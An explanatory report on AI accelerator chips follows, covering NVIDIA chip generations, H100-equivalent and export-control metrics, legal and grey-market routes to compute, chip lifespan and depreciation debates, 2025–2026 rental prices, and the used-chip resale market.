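# Used, grey-market and export-restricted AI chips and access to frontier compute

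## AI chips, their generations and the ways to obtain them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor works through a grid a few entries at a time, while an AI chip handles thousands at once. The largest seller is the American company NVIDIA, which started out making graphics processors (GPUs), found that their design suited AI, and still calls its AI chips GPUs.

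NVIDIA releases a faster chip nearly every year, and the biggest AI developers and cloud companies buy it by the tens or hundreds of thousands. *Frontier compute* means the newest generation of chips in the quantities those leading developers use. *Deployed compute* means all the AI chips installed and running at a given time, whatever their age. Most developers have nothing close to frontier compute. They run older chips, buy used ones or rent. Developers in China also face US export controls. The US introduced these in October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

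### Training, inference and what limits them

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running a very large amount of text through it, comparing its predictions with the actual text, and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. Inference runs the finished model to produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while a single inference request may need one or a few chips for seconds.

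How well a chip does either job depends mostly on four properties. One is arithmetic speed, the number of operations it can perform per second. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles the speed but reduces precision. Datasheets quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second on that basis. Its ordinary, or dense, speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, and dense speeds are the ones to use when comparing chips.

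A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 GB. That fits in an H100's 80 GB and leaves a little room for the record of each conversation, which the chip must also store. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least thirteen H100s, or four of the newer B300s.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, and it is often the bottleneck for inference. To produce one token for one user, a chip running the 70-billion-parameter model has to read all 70 GB. At the H100's 3.35 TB per second, this takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits output to roughly 48 tokens per second. The H100 could do the roughly 140 billion operations for that token in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, so operators serve many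 users in one batch to share each read. Training already processes many tokens per read, so it depends much more on arithmetic speed.

The links between chips matter once a job needs more than one chip. Training splits a model across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves all of them idle. NVIDIA's fast link, NVLink, connects chips within a server or rack, while slower networking connects one server to the next. In an eight-chip B200 server, according to NVIDIA's specifications, each chip has 1.8 TB per second of bandwidth to the other chips in the server and about 0.1 TB per second to everything outside it.

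### NVIDIA's data-centre chips since 2020

NVIDIA names its chips after their designs, with A for Ampere, H for Hopper and B for Blackwell, followed by Rubin. All speeds in the table are for dense calculations.

| Chip | First shipped | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink per chip | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 624 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 400 W |
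| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | End of 2024 | 4,500–5,000 | 180–192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,000–1,200 W |
| B300 | Second half of 2025 | 4,500–5,000 | Up to 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Up to 1,400 W |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17,500 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 1,800 W (assumed) |

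The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its speed is NVIDIA's figure for 8-bit whole numbers. Where the Blackwell rows show a range of speeds, the lower figure is for eight-chip servers. The higher one comes from NVIDIA's comparison of chip generations and matches the chip versions in its 72-chip racks. The B300's shipping date comes from *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, and Rubin's comes from the schedule in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

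The figures in Rubin's row are the least settled. In November 2026 NVIDIA described its Rubin rack as "now in full production" and listed 19.2 TB per second of memory bandwidth for each chip, down from 22 in its preliminary June datasheet. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected closer to 20, because memory suppliers were struggling to meet NVIDIA's target. The power figure is even less certain. The 1,800 W is an assumption behind one performance comparison in the June datasheet, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* put the figure at 2,300 W.

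Even so, arithmetic speed has clearly risen faster than memory bandwidth. From the A100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed rose 28-fold and memory bandwidth a little over ninefold. An old chip is therefore much further behind in arithmetic than in reading its memory, which suggests it may become outdated faster for some jobs than for others. The H200 is an exception, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. On these figures, an A100 also uses five or six times as much electricity per operation as a Rubin chip, which adds to its owner's running costs.

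NVIDIA's sales shift quickly to newer chips. By January 2026, the B300, then only months old, brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to estimates reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100 had been the most widely used AI chip as recently as 2024. Buyers who want a chip that old increasingly have to look outside NVIDIA's current production.

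### Two units for counting compute

Since a Rubin chip and an A100 are such different objects, a plain count of chips is not much use. Researchers mostly count in H100-equivalents (H100e). The method, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI trends, is to divide a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For the A100:

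624 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.315

A thousand A100s therefore equal about 315 H100e. A B200 equals 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, depending on which of the two published speeds one uses, and a Rubin chip equals 8.8 H100e.

The unit also covers other makers' chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the seventh version equals about 2.3 H100e. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the Ascend series, which includes the 910C. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts the 910C as roughly 0.77 H100e but questions whether Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications indicate.

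H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It fails most clearly for the H20, which IFP, a Washington think tank, describes as a downgraded Hopper chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with export thresholds. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than a full H100 at serving finished models. The effective capacity of a stock of H20s therefore depends on how its owner uses it. Epoch tried to address this problem with an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of growth. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

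The other unit, total processing performance (TPP), belongs to the US export rules. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying speed by bit length makes TPP nearly independent of the number format. The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, but each operation counts for twice as many bits, so its TPP is still 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP because its arithmetic is the same, while a B200 reaches at least 36,000. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way to case-by-case licences for exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is within both limits, but the B200 exceeds both.

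### Ways to obtain compute

The simplest way to obtain AI chips is to buy them new from the maker or its authorised sellers, usually in complete servers. This is lawful for buyers in most of the world, and the obstacles are money, waiting time and electricity. NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kW, far more than an ordinary office can power and cool. A buyer in China may lawfully buy Chinese chips and whatever foreign chips the export rules allow at the time. The permitted foreign chips have changed repeatedly. According to ChinaTalk, the A100 was followed by slowed-down versions of the A100 and H100, and then by the H20, whose sale stopped in April 2025.

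Customers who rent AI chips don't have to buy them or provide a building to house them. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips, as do smaller specialists known as neoclouds. Renting is lawful for any customer whom the rules do not bar. Even leading developers rent, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the compute a company uses separately from the compute it owns. Customers can rent the newest chips or choose an older generation because it is cheaper.

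The secondary market covers all chips sold by anyone other than the maker or its authorised sellers. "Used" and "grey-market" describe different trades within it, though people often treat them as the same. The used market is the lawful resale of chips that have already been in service, such as A100s that a cloud company has replaced. A buyer in Germany or Texas needs no special permission to purchase them. But export controls do not depend on a chip's age, so a model that needs a licence to go to China when new still needs one after four years of use.

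The grey market consists of sales outside the maker's authorised channels, and many of the chips in it are new. Some of these sales break no export rule. For example, a company that ordered too many servers may sell the unopened surplus to a broker. The sale may breach a contract and leave the final buyer without a warranty, but the chips need never enter a restricted country. The grey market also includes *smuggled chips*, which are moved into a country in breach of export controls. This is illegal under US law whether the chips are new or used. Smugglers have good reason to prefer new chips, because buyers cannot get the most powerful ones lawfully. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that the B200, then the current generation, was the most popular and most available model among chips smuggled into China in 2025. Buyers of smuggled B200s get recent hardware but no support from NVIDIA,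 and it is uncertain how well large clusters keep working without it.

A company in a restricted country can also use chips through *remote access*, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without possessing the chips, as when a Chinese company runs its work on a cluster in Malaysia. This is technically ordinary renting, but it is a separate case legally because a rule about shipping chips does not by itself cover a customer who only sends data to them. In 2026, ChinaTalk called the controls on remote access "weak-to-nonexistent" and estimated that such access gave China more compute than any other single source. It considered this its most uncertain estimate, since cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

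These channels leave buyers at different distances from the frontier. A start-up with used A100s is three chip designs behind Rubin, while a Chinese company renting B200s in Malaysia is one behind but could lose access if the rules change. Quantity also matters, since a few hundred of even the newest chips are not frontier compute. The question is how far these channels narrow the gap, and for which kinds of work.

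## When an older AI chip stops being worth running

The number of older chips that reach other users depends on when their first owners give them up, and owners seldom wait for a chip to break. A chip's *physical life* ends when it fails. Its *economic life* ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or when a better chip could use the same power more profitably. Its *accounting life* is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Public arguments about AI chips often confuse these, for example by treating evidence that a chip has fallen behind newer ones as evidence that it burns out.

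### How long the chips physically last

The best-known failure count comes from Meta. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and errors in the chips' memory caused another 72. Most of the rest came from software bugs, network equipment and unplanned maintenance on the host machines.

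Chips in a training run depend on one another, so a single fault stops all 16,384. A reset or a new cable can clear many faults, so an interruption does not necessarily mean that a chip has died. Meta's engineers restarted the job from its last saved state after each interruption, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The 419 interruptions in 54 days average out to one per chip every six years, or slightly less.

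The count gives a rough upper limit on permanent chip failures. If each of the 148 GPU faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 6% of its chips a year, and 83% would still have been running after three years. If each memory error had also destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 9% a year, with 75% still running after three years.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the shortest estimates of physical life. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an October 2025 essay from Princeton's technology policy centre, put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, partly because of physical wear. The evidence for wear was one unnamed Google architect's estimate that a GPU at typical utilisation survives one or two years, or three at most. Meta's H100s were fairly new when it logged their failures, so many could still fail as they age. But Google was still running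 seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation in late 2025, according to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro that Ma (2025) summarised in *What happens to old AI chips?* for *Fortune*.

Newer fleet data cover errors more than permanent failures. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) analyzes two and a half years of records from a university supercomputer with 1,056 A100s and H100s. Memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s, but the H100s' other critical hardware was more reliable. Neither this study nor Meta's followed chips until they wore out, so the physical lifespan of an H100 remains unknown, though it is probably well over three years.

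### When an owner should switch a chip off

Once an owner has paid for a chip, the purchase price no longer matters to the decision to keep it running. What matters is whether the next hour of operation brings in more than it costs. The income is the hourly rent multiplied by utilisation, meaning here the share of hours for which a customer pays. (A company that uses its own chips can substitute the rent it would otherwise pay someone else.) The costs are electricity, including cooling, and upkeep, which covers repairs, staff and space. The owner should keep the chip while

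rent × utilisation > electricity + upkeep

and while the chip's expected surplus is worth more than its resale price.

This rule assumes that the old chip isn't in the way of anything. At many sites it is, because the grid connection is full and a new server can go in only if an old one comes out. The owner then has to compare what each chip earns per kilowatt. For the old chip, that is the surplus above divided by its power draw. The new chip must also cover its own purchase cost, since the owner has not yet spent that money:

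(rent × utilisation − electricity − upkeep − purchase cost per hour) ÷ kilowatts

The table works both rules through for three generations of chip.

| Per chip, per hour | A100 | H100 | B200 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1.35 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Income at 70% utilisation | $0.95 | $2.30 | $4.73 |
| Electricity at 12 cents per kWh | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.21 |
| Upkeep | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Surplus before purchase cost | $0.55 | $1.85 | $4.22 |
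| Purchase cost over five years | Already paid | Already paid | $1.37 |
| Share of server power | 0.81 kW | 1.28 kW | 1.79 kW |
| Surplus per kilowatt | $0.68 | $1.45 | $1.59 |

The H100 and B200 rents are for 7 September 2026 and come from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, as reported in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The A100's rent dates from the market's low point in late 2025, so its column is pessimistic. Power is the maximum draw of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers (6.5, 10.2 and 14.3 kW) divided by eight. The utilisation, electricity price and upkeep are round assumptions.

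The table's $60,000 purchase cost for the B200 is an inference. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, stated that a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months when a B200 rents for $8.92 an hour. At that price, nine months of nonstop rental would bring in about $59,000, which is rounded up in the table.

By the first rule, all three chips are well worth running. An H100 breaks even at a rent of about 64 cents an hour, a fifth of its September rent. Even at the late-2025 rent of about $2.10, it would have earned $1.47 an hour after idle time and used only 15 cents of electricity. The price of power would have had to rise nearly tenfold, to about $1.15 per kilowatt-hour, before electricity alone cost more than the chip earned.

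The decision is much closer when power is scarce. A new B200 earns more per kilowatt than an H100 that its owner has already paid for, but only by 14 cents, and only if its rent stays at September's level for five years. If the owner expects only four good years from the B200, the H100 earns more. Interest on the $60,000 would further favour keeping the old chip. The A100's column, which makes it look like the obvious chip to remove, uses an old price. If its rent had risen in proportion to the H100's, it would earn $1.33 per kilowatt, and the decision to remove it would also be close.

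Rents on new chips can also change fast enough to reverse the decision on whether to replace an older one. Ornn's B200 price was $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, according to a blog post by the investor Tunguz, and $4.95 six weeks later. At the lower rent and 70% utilisation, a new B200 would not have covered its purchase cost, so there was no case for removing an H100 to make room for one.

An owner also cannot lock in the September price for five years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares data-centre contracts by length. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, disclosed revenue of about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, by Cape Fear's calculations from company filings. Construction cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt when spread over the same five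 years. Even on the best of those five-year contracts, a B200 would earn less per kilowatt than the H100 in the table, though an H100 on a five-year contract would also earn less than the table shows.

### How companies write the cost off

A chip's accounting life is management's estimate of how long the chip will be useful. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 usually spreads the expense over that period, and the yearly share is called depreciation. This comes to $5,000 a year over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The total is the same, but the longer schedule makes profits look higher in the early years and lower in the later ones.

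The large cloud companies have lengthened their depreciation schedules since 2020. Amazon went from three years to four for its servers in January 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all using six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave also used six years as of November 2025, while Lambda used five and Nebius four. Companies adopted the six-year standard before most of the spending on AI chips, when they were thinking mainly of ordinary servers.

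Amazon has since partly reversed course. In its annual report for 2024, it said that from January 2025 it would depreciate a subset of its servers and networking equipment over five years instead of six, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its server depreciation schedule to five and a half years the same month. In his spring 2026 shareholder letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the useful life of the chips, servers and networking gear in the company's cloud division at five to six years.

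Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers one of the few records of when a large operator withdrew old AI hardware. It announced that it would retire its machines with NVIDIA K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips launched. Machines with the V100, the A100's predecessor, followed in September 2025, after about seven and a half years. These dates come second-hand from Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*. Ornn has an interest in the subject because it sells price data and argues that owners should buy financial protection against falling chip values.

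The Azure figures also count from a chip's launch, and cloud companies keep installing a model for years afterwards. A V100 that Azure bought in 2020 would have had five years of service. Customers were still using the V100 more than seven years after launch, but the figures are equally consistent with an average of five or six years per machine. Azure's older chips also competed for less power and served a much smaller AI market than the H100 does now.

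SiliconANGLE says chips stay in service for years because they move to less demanding jobs as they age. In its scheme, a chip trains large models in its first two years, answers users' live requests in the next two and handles work that can wait in the last two. SiliconANGLE still expects the big clouds to shorten their schedules to five years as NVIDIA releases new chips more often. The scheme is plausible, but it's an analyst's framework with no fleet data behind it, and SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are its sponsors or clients.

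### The case that the chips lose their value sooner

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, made the most prominent accusation against these schedules in November 2025. He called the stretching of depreciation "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His estimate assumes the chips have much shorter useful lives than the companies expect.

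In an example from Kshirsagar's essay, if Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years, replacing each year's purchases costs about $13 billion a year. Depreciating the hardware over six years puts only about half of that in the accounts. Kshirsagar worried that the lower reported cost lets the big companies underprice AI services while customers are choosing suppliers. The accounts eventually show the full cost, but by then the customers may find it hard to leave.

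Ma reports that Alpine Macro gave three replies to Burry. Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Demand for inference is growing, and a larger number of old chips can often do that work in place of new ones. Chinese buyers also want more chips than they can get, including through the black market. The inference argument is the most persuasive. Software gains usually help new chips too, so they raise an old chip's output more than its competitiveness, and a US cloud company can't plan on selling its old servers on the black market.

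*The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports a pessimistic estimate by Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates. He calculated that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but was losing more than $4,400 by its fourth. He concluded that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, because cloud companies short of electricity want the chips that do the most work per watt, and each new generation does much more.

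Brightman considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital, which is a stricter test than the rule for switching it off. Depreciation is a cost the owner has already incurred, so a chip can fail this test and still be well worth running. The test suits an investor judging whether buying the chip was a good idea.

The H100 began shipping in 2022, so the oldest reached their fourth year around 2026, and the prediction can be checked against rents. With the assumptions in the table, an H100 earning $3.28 an hour produces a surplus of about $16,200 a year. Subtracting $5,000 of depreciation (a $30,000 price over six years) and $3,000 for capital at 10% leaves a profit of about $8,200. At the late-2025 rent of $2.10, the profit is roughly $900. A loss of $4,400 would require a rent of about $1.23, or about $1.67 if the chip and its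 share of the server cost $40,000.

Brightman's fourth-year loss requires a lower rent than the market reached even at its low point. This is probably because his forecast starts from rents near the 2023 peak. His second-year profit of $36,000 means clearing more than $4 for every hour of the year, which was possible only around that time. A forecast that starts from such high rents will show a steep fall almost regardless of what happens next.

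Burry's charge holds up somewhat better because it is about the size of each year's expense. The H100's rent fell by about 55% in the roughly three years from its launch to late 2025, while a six-year schedule had written off half its cost. The chip's value had probably fallen further than its rent, because value depends on all the rent a chip has yet to earn, and the H100 had fewer earning years left. Six years looked generous at that point. By September 2026 the rent was only 30% below the launch rate, which made the same schedule look cautious. The rents at neither date support a life of two or three years, and A100s, first shipped in 2020, still rent widely enough for SemiAnalysis to publish an hourly price index for them.

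### What the rental record shows

The H100 first rented for about $4.70 an hour. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* recounts that the price went above $8 in the rush of 2023, when an owner charging $4.70 could recover the investment in less than a year and a half. Then the ordered chips arrived, and prices fell. The training company AI CERTs, a weak source for prices, reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data averaged $2.36 in June 2025, down from $3.06 some months earlier. By late 2025 an H100 cost about $2.10 an hour and an A100 about $1.35.

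Rents then rose through 2026. Ornn's price for the four-year-old H100 rose 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. Its B200 price rose about 40% in the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92. These last figures come from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

The same article gives SemiAnalysis' B200 price for early December as $6.62, a quarter below Ornn's. Gaps this large are normal because the indexes measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two of them for mid-October. One put the price at $2.74 an hour, based on completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, with more weight given to larger deals and less to extreme prices. The other put it at $3.53, the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers.

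Advertised rates tend to be higher than what many customers pay, because large users negotiate and the biggest clouds are slow to change their list prices. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs. An index can therefore move just because its mix of providers changes. SemiAnalysis tries to limit this effect in its hourly index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices.

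Spot prices, for chips rented on demand, respond fastest to a shortage and swing the most. Ornn's H100 price ranged from the mid-$2 range to above $3 in the 30 days before its September reading. Contract prices are steadier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of one-year H100 contracts, based on surveys of neoclouds and buyers and checked against actual deals. SemiAnalysis helps arrange some of these deals, which gives it good information but also a stake in the market. One-year contracts may be the most useful gauge of how tight supply is, according to an analysis reposted by the brokerage LongPort, because they capture demand from customers outside the big AI laboratories, which mostly sign for four or five years.

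Whether it looks worthwhile to replace an H100 with a B200 can depend on the choice of price index. At Ornn's September prices, the two chips earn almost the same surplus per kilowatt. If the H100 were instead valued at the October transaction price of $2.74, while the B200 stayed at Ornn's rent, the H100's surplus would fall to about $1.15 per kilowatt. Replacement would then look clearly worthwhile, but much of the difference would come from mixing two price measures.

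Rents rose in 2026 on every index, and most of the evidence points to a shortage of new chips as the reason. The Korean report attributes the H100's rise to companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips and took older ones instead. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of cloud providers published by SemiAnalysis in September, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). LongPort's analysis adds that customers who already held capacity would not give it back even at much higher prices. The discount on long contracts is also consistent with a shortage. Five-year contracts would not be priced at less than half the short-term rate if customers and cloud companies expected 2026 rents to last, even allowing for the security these contracts give the seller and for some of them dating from before the rise.

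Growing demand for work that old chips do well also played a part. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an August 2026 analysis by the investment firm Galaxy, linked higher H100 rents and utilisation to new open models, which anyone can download and run. Demand from those models would be a more lasting source of income for old chips than demand from customers waiting for Blackwell. But rents rose while new chips were running short, and price data alone can't separate the two effects.

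By late November the shortage looked less certain. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who knew of start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its AI data centres, cut its Blackwell price from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic handed some chips back, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. New restrictions on Chinese customers' remote access freed more capacity, perhaps a gigawatt by one neocloud executive's estimate.

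The index companies saw little effect. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the restrictions had caused a one-time dip in on-demand prices, and Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that, in a separate series of "implied" prices, the B200 rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 while the newer B300 fell 5.7%. SpaceX's cut is consistent with a rising index, since $11 was still above most B200 readings.

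A squeeze on the companies that pay to rent the chips may matter more in the long run. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down in 2026 while chip rents rose, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. A company that sells tokens for less each month can't keep paying more for the chips that produce them unless each chip's output rises just as fast.

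The low point in rents in late 2025 is therefore better evidence of older chips' durability than the boom that followed. New chips were easier to get and H100 rents had fallen by more than half, but both older chips still earned more than twice their break-even rent. The H100 rented for $2.10 against a break-even of 64 cents, and the A100 for $1.35 against 57 cents. If Blackwell and Rubin chips become plentiful, owners with spare power could keep running both older chips through another fall of that size. Owners without spare power would start replacing them much earlier, once a new chip's extra earnings per kilowatt covered its price.

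## How used AI chips are resold, and to whom

Owners that remove old chips to free up power can still sell them. Many of these sales go through IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms, which clear out, wipe and resell companies' computers.

### From the first data centre to the second

The ITAD company disconnects the servers, records them and takes them away. Disposal firms urge owners to hurry. Josh Humm of Dynamic Lifecycle Innovations said in Data Center Frontier's *DCF Trends Summit* that equipment is worth more the sooner it leaves the building. ReluTech, a dealer, says hardware can lose up to 40% of its value if it isn't resold within about 60 days. Both firms earn money from quick disposals, and losses that steep can't have been general in 2026, when prices for some used chips rose.

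Data wiping comes next, mostly on the server's drives, because an AI chip's own memory empties when the power goes off. In a survey on IT disposal that Resource Recycling (2026) covered in January, 52% of respondents cited NIST 800-88, a US government standard for wiping, and only 8% had adopted IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard for newer kinds of storage. About a quarter still referred to an obsolete Defense Department standard that predates solid-state drives.

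The ITAD company then tests the machines, grades their condition and decides whether to sell them whole or strip them for parts. Linda Li, an executive at the parent company of the ITAD firm Re-Teck, told Resource Recycling (2026) in March that image-recognition systems now identify a machine's model and cosmetic grade in seconds. Tests can confirm that a chip works but provide little information about its history. ABI Research, a technology research firm, considers the used market "still in the early stages", partly because buyers often can't establish where a chip came from or how hard its first owner ran it.

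*Used* chips are generally sold as is, while *refurbished* ones have passed tests and may carry a warranty. A refurbished H100 costs 15 to 25 percentage points more than a used one, presumably measured against the new price, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a guide published by the computing company Luxor. Old servers may also need new memory and drives, which became much more expensive from late 2025.

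The hardware then goes to a reseller, a broker or an online marketplace. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, which already matched customers with rented computing capacity, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished chips, mainly H100s and A100s. A buyer submits a request, and the company finds suppliers and helps with shipping and completing the deal. Requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). But the company gave no figure for completed sales at the launch.

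### Who sells, who buys and who keeps

The main sellers are large cloud companies replacing old servers, according to Philpot. Other sellers include businesses that have ended AI projects and some Bitcoin miners that had moved into AI. Small clouds are the main buyers, followed by start-ups, universities and companies that run models on their own machines, for example to keep confidential data in-house. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market analysis by a firm that values collateral for lenders, lists similar buyers for the A100.

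US export rules keep Chinese companies out of the lawful market for advanced chips, so Barkr advises lenders to assume a lower price in a forced sale. Chinese demand is strong, though. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that old A100 servers in China had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

Buying a used H100 server instead of a new B300 server saves 18% to 32% for the same computing power. Philpot puts a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, about a third of the roughly $500,000 price of a new server with eight B300s. But each B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the used server costs $18,750 to $22,500 per H100e and the new one about $27,500. Getting a machine quickly may matter more to buyers than the saving. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked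 all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

Large owners have good reasons not to sell. At the September 2026 rent and the costs assumed earlier, an H100 earns a surplus of about $16,200 a year. Selling it for $20,000 brings in only as much as about 15 months of that surplus, so a sale makes sense mainly if a new chip will replace it.

When a contract ends, the owner often keeps the rack in place and rents it out again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *The Second Contract* that owners do this because a hall with power, cooling and networking is scarcer than the chips inside it. It also reports that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell their GPU servers. CoreWeave has instead signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip first shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's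 aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Some lenders also plan to rent out chips rather than sell them. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. McNulty doubts the lenders know what they would be getting, because a cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the staff who know its faults are still there.

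### What limits reuse

NVIDIA sells the A100 and H100 in two forms. The PCIe version is a card that fits many ordinary servers. The SXM version, which large clusters use, is a module that typically sits on a board with seven others and needs a server built to power and cool that board. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a compilation of mostly asking prices, cites a forum comment that 40 GB A100 modules sell for as little as $2,500 because few people can use them. A seller had asked $4,500 for the 40 GB PCIe version a year earlier. In Barkr's early transaction data, complete eight-GPU servers sold about four times as fast as single PCIe cards.

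The buyer also needs somewhere to put the server. Most older systems are air-cooled, which ABI Research counts as an advantage for companies without liquid cooling. NVIDIA's 72-chip Blackwell racks are liquid-cooled and use much more power, so they will suit fewer second owners. Li has argued that owners should plan a second use before they first install the hardware, or valuable machines may end up idle (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

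Warranties are short and seldom transfer when a chip is resold. IntuitionLabs found that one reseller, ServerMonkey, covers most servers for a year, while another, Alta Technologies, gives 90 days on most listings and three years under a separate programme. ServerMonkey's warranty and Alta's three-year warranty end if the buyer resells the hardware. NVIDIA publishes no standard warranty period for its data-centre chips and tells customers to check the warranty on each unit.

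Buyers also have difficulty finding large lots of identical servers. These lots matter most for training, where one slow or faulty server holds up the rest. A buyer who assembles a cluster from many small sellers has to deal with differences in memory size, network cards and history.

One such lot came up for sale in October 2026, when the vendor Core 4 Solutions listed a whole used supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The machine had 300 racks, each with four servers of eight A100s, for a total of 9,600 chips. If each server draws as much power as NVIDIA's own eight-A100 server, the buyer would need 7.8 MW, not counting cooling.

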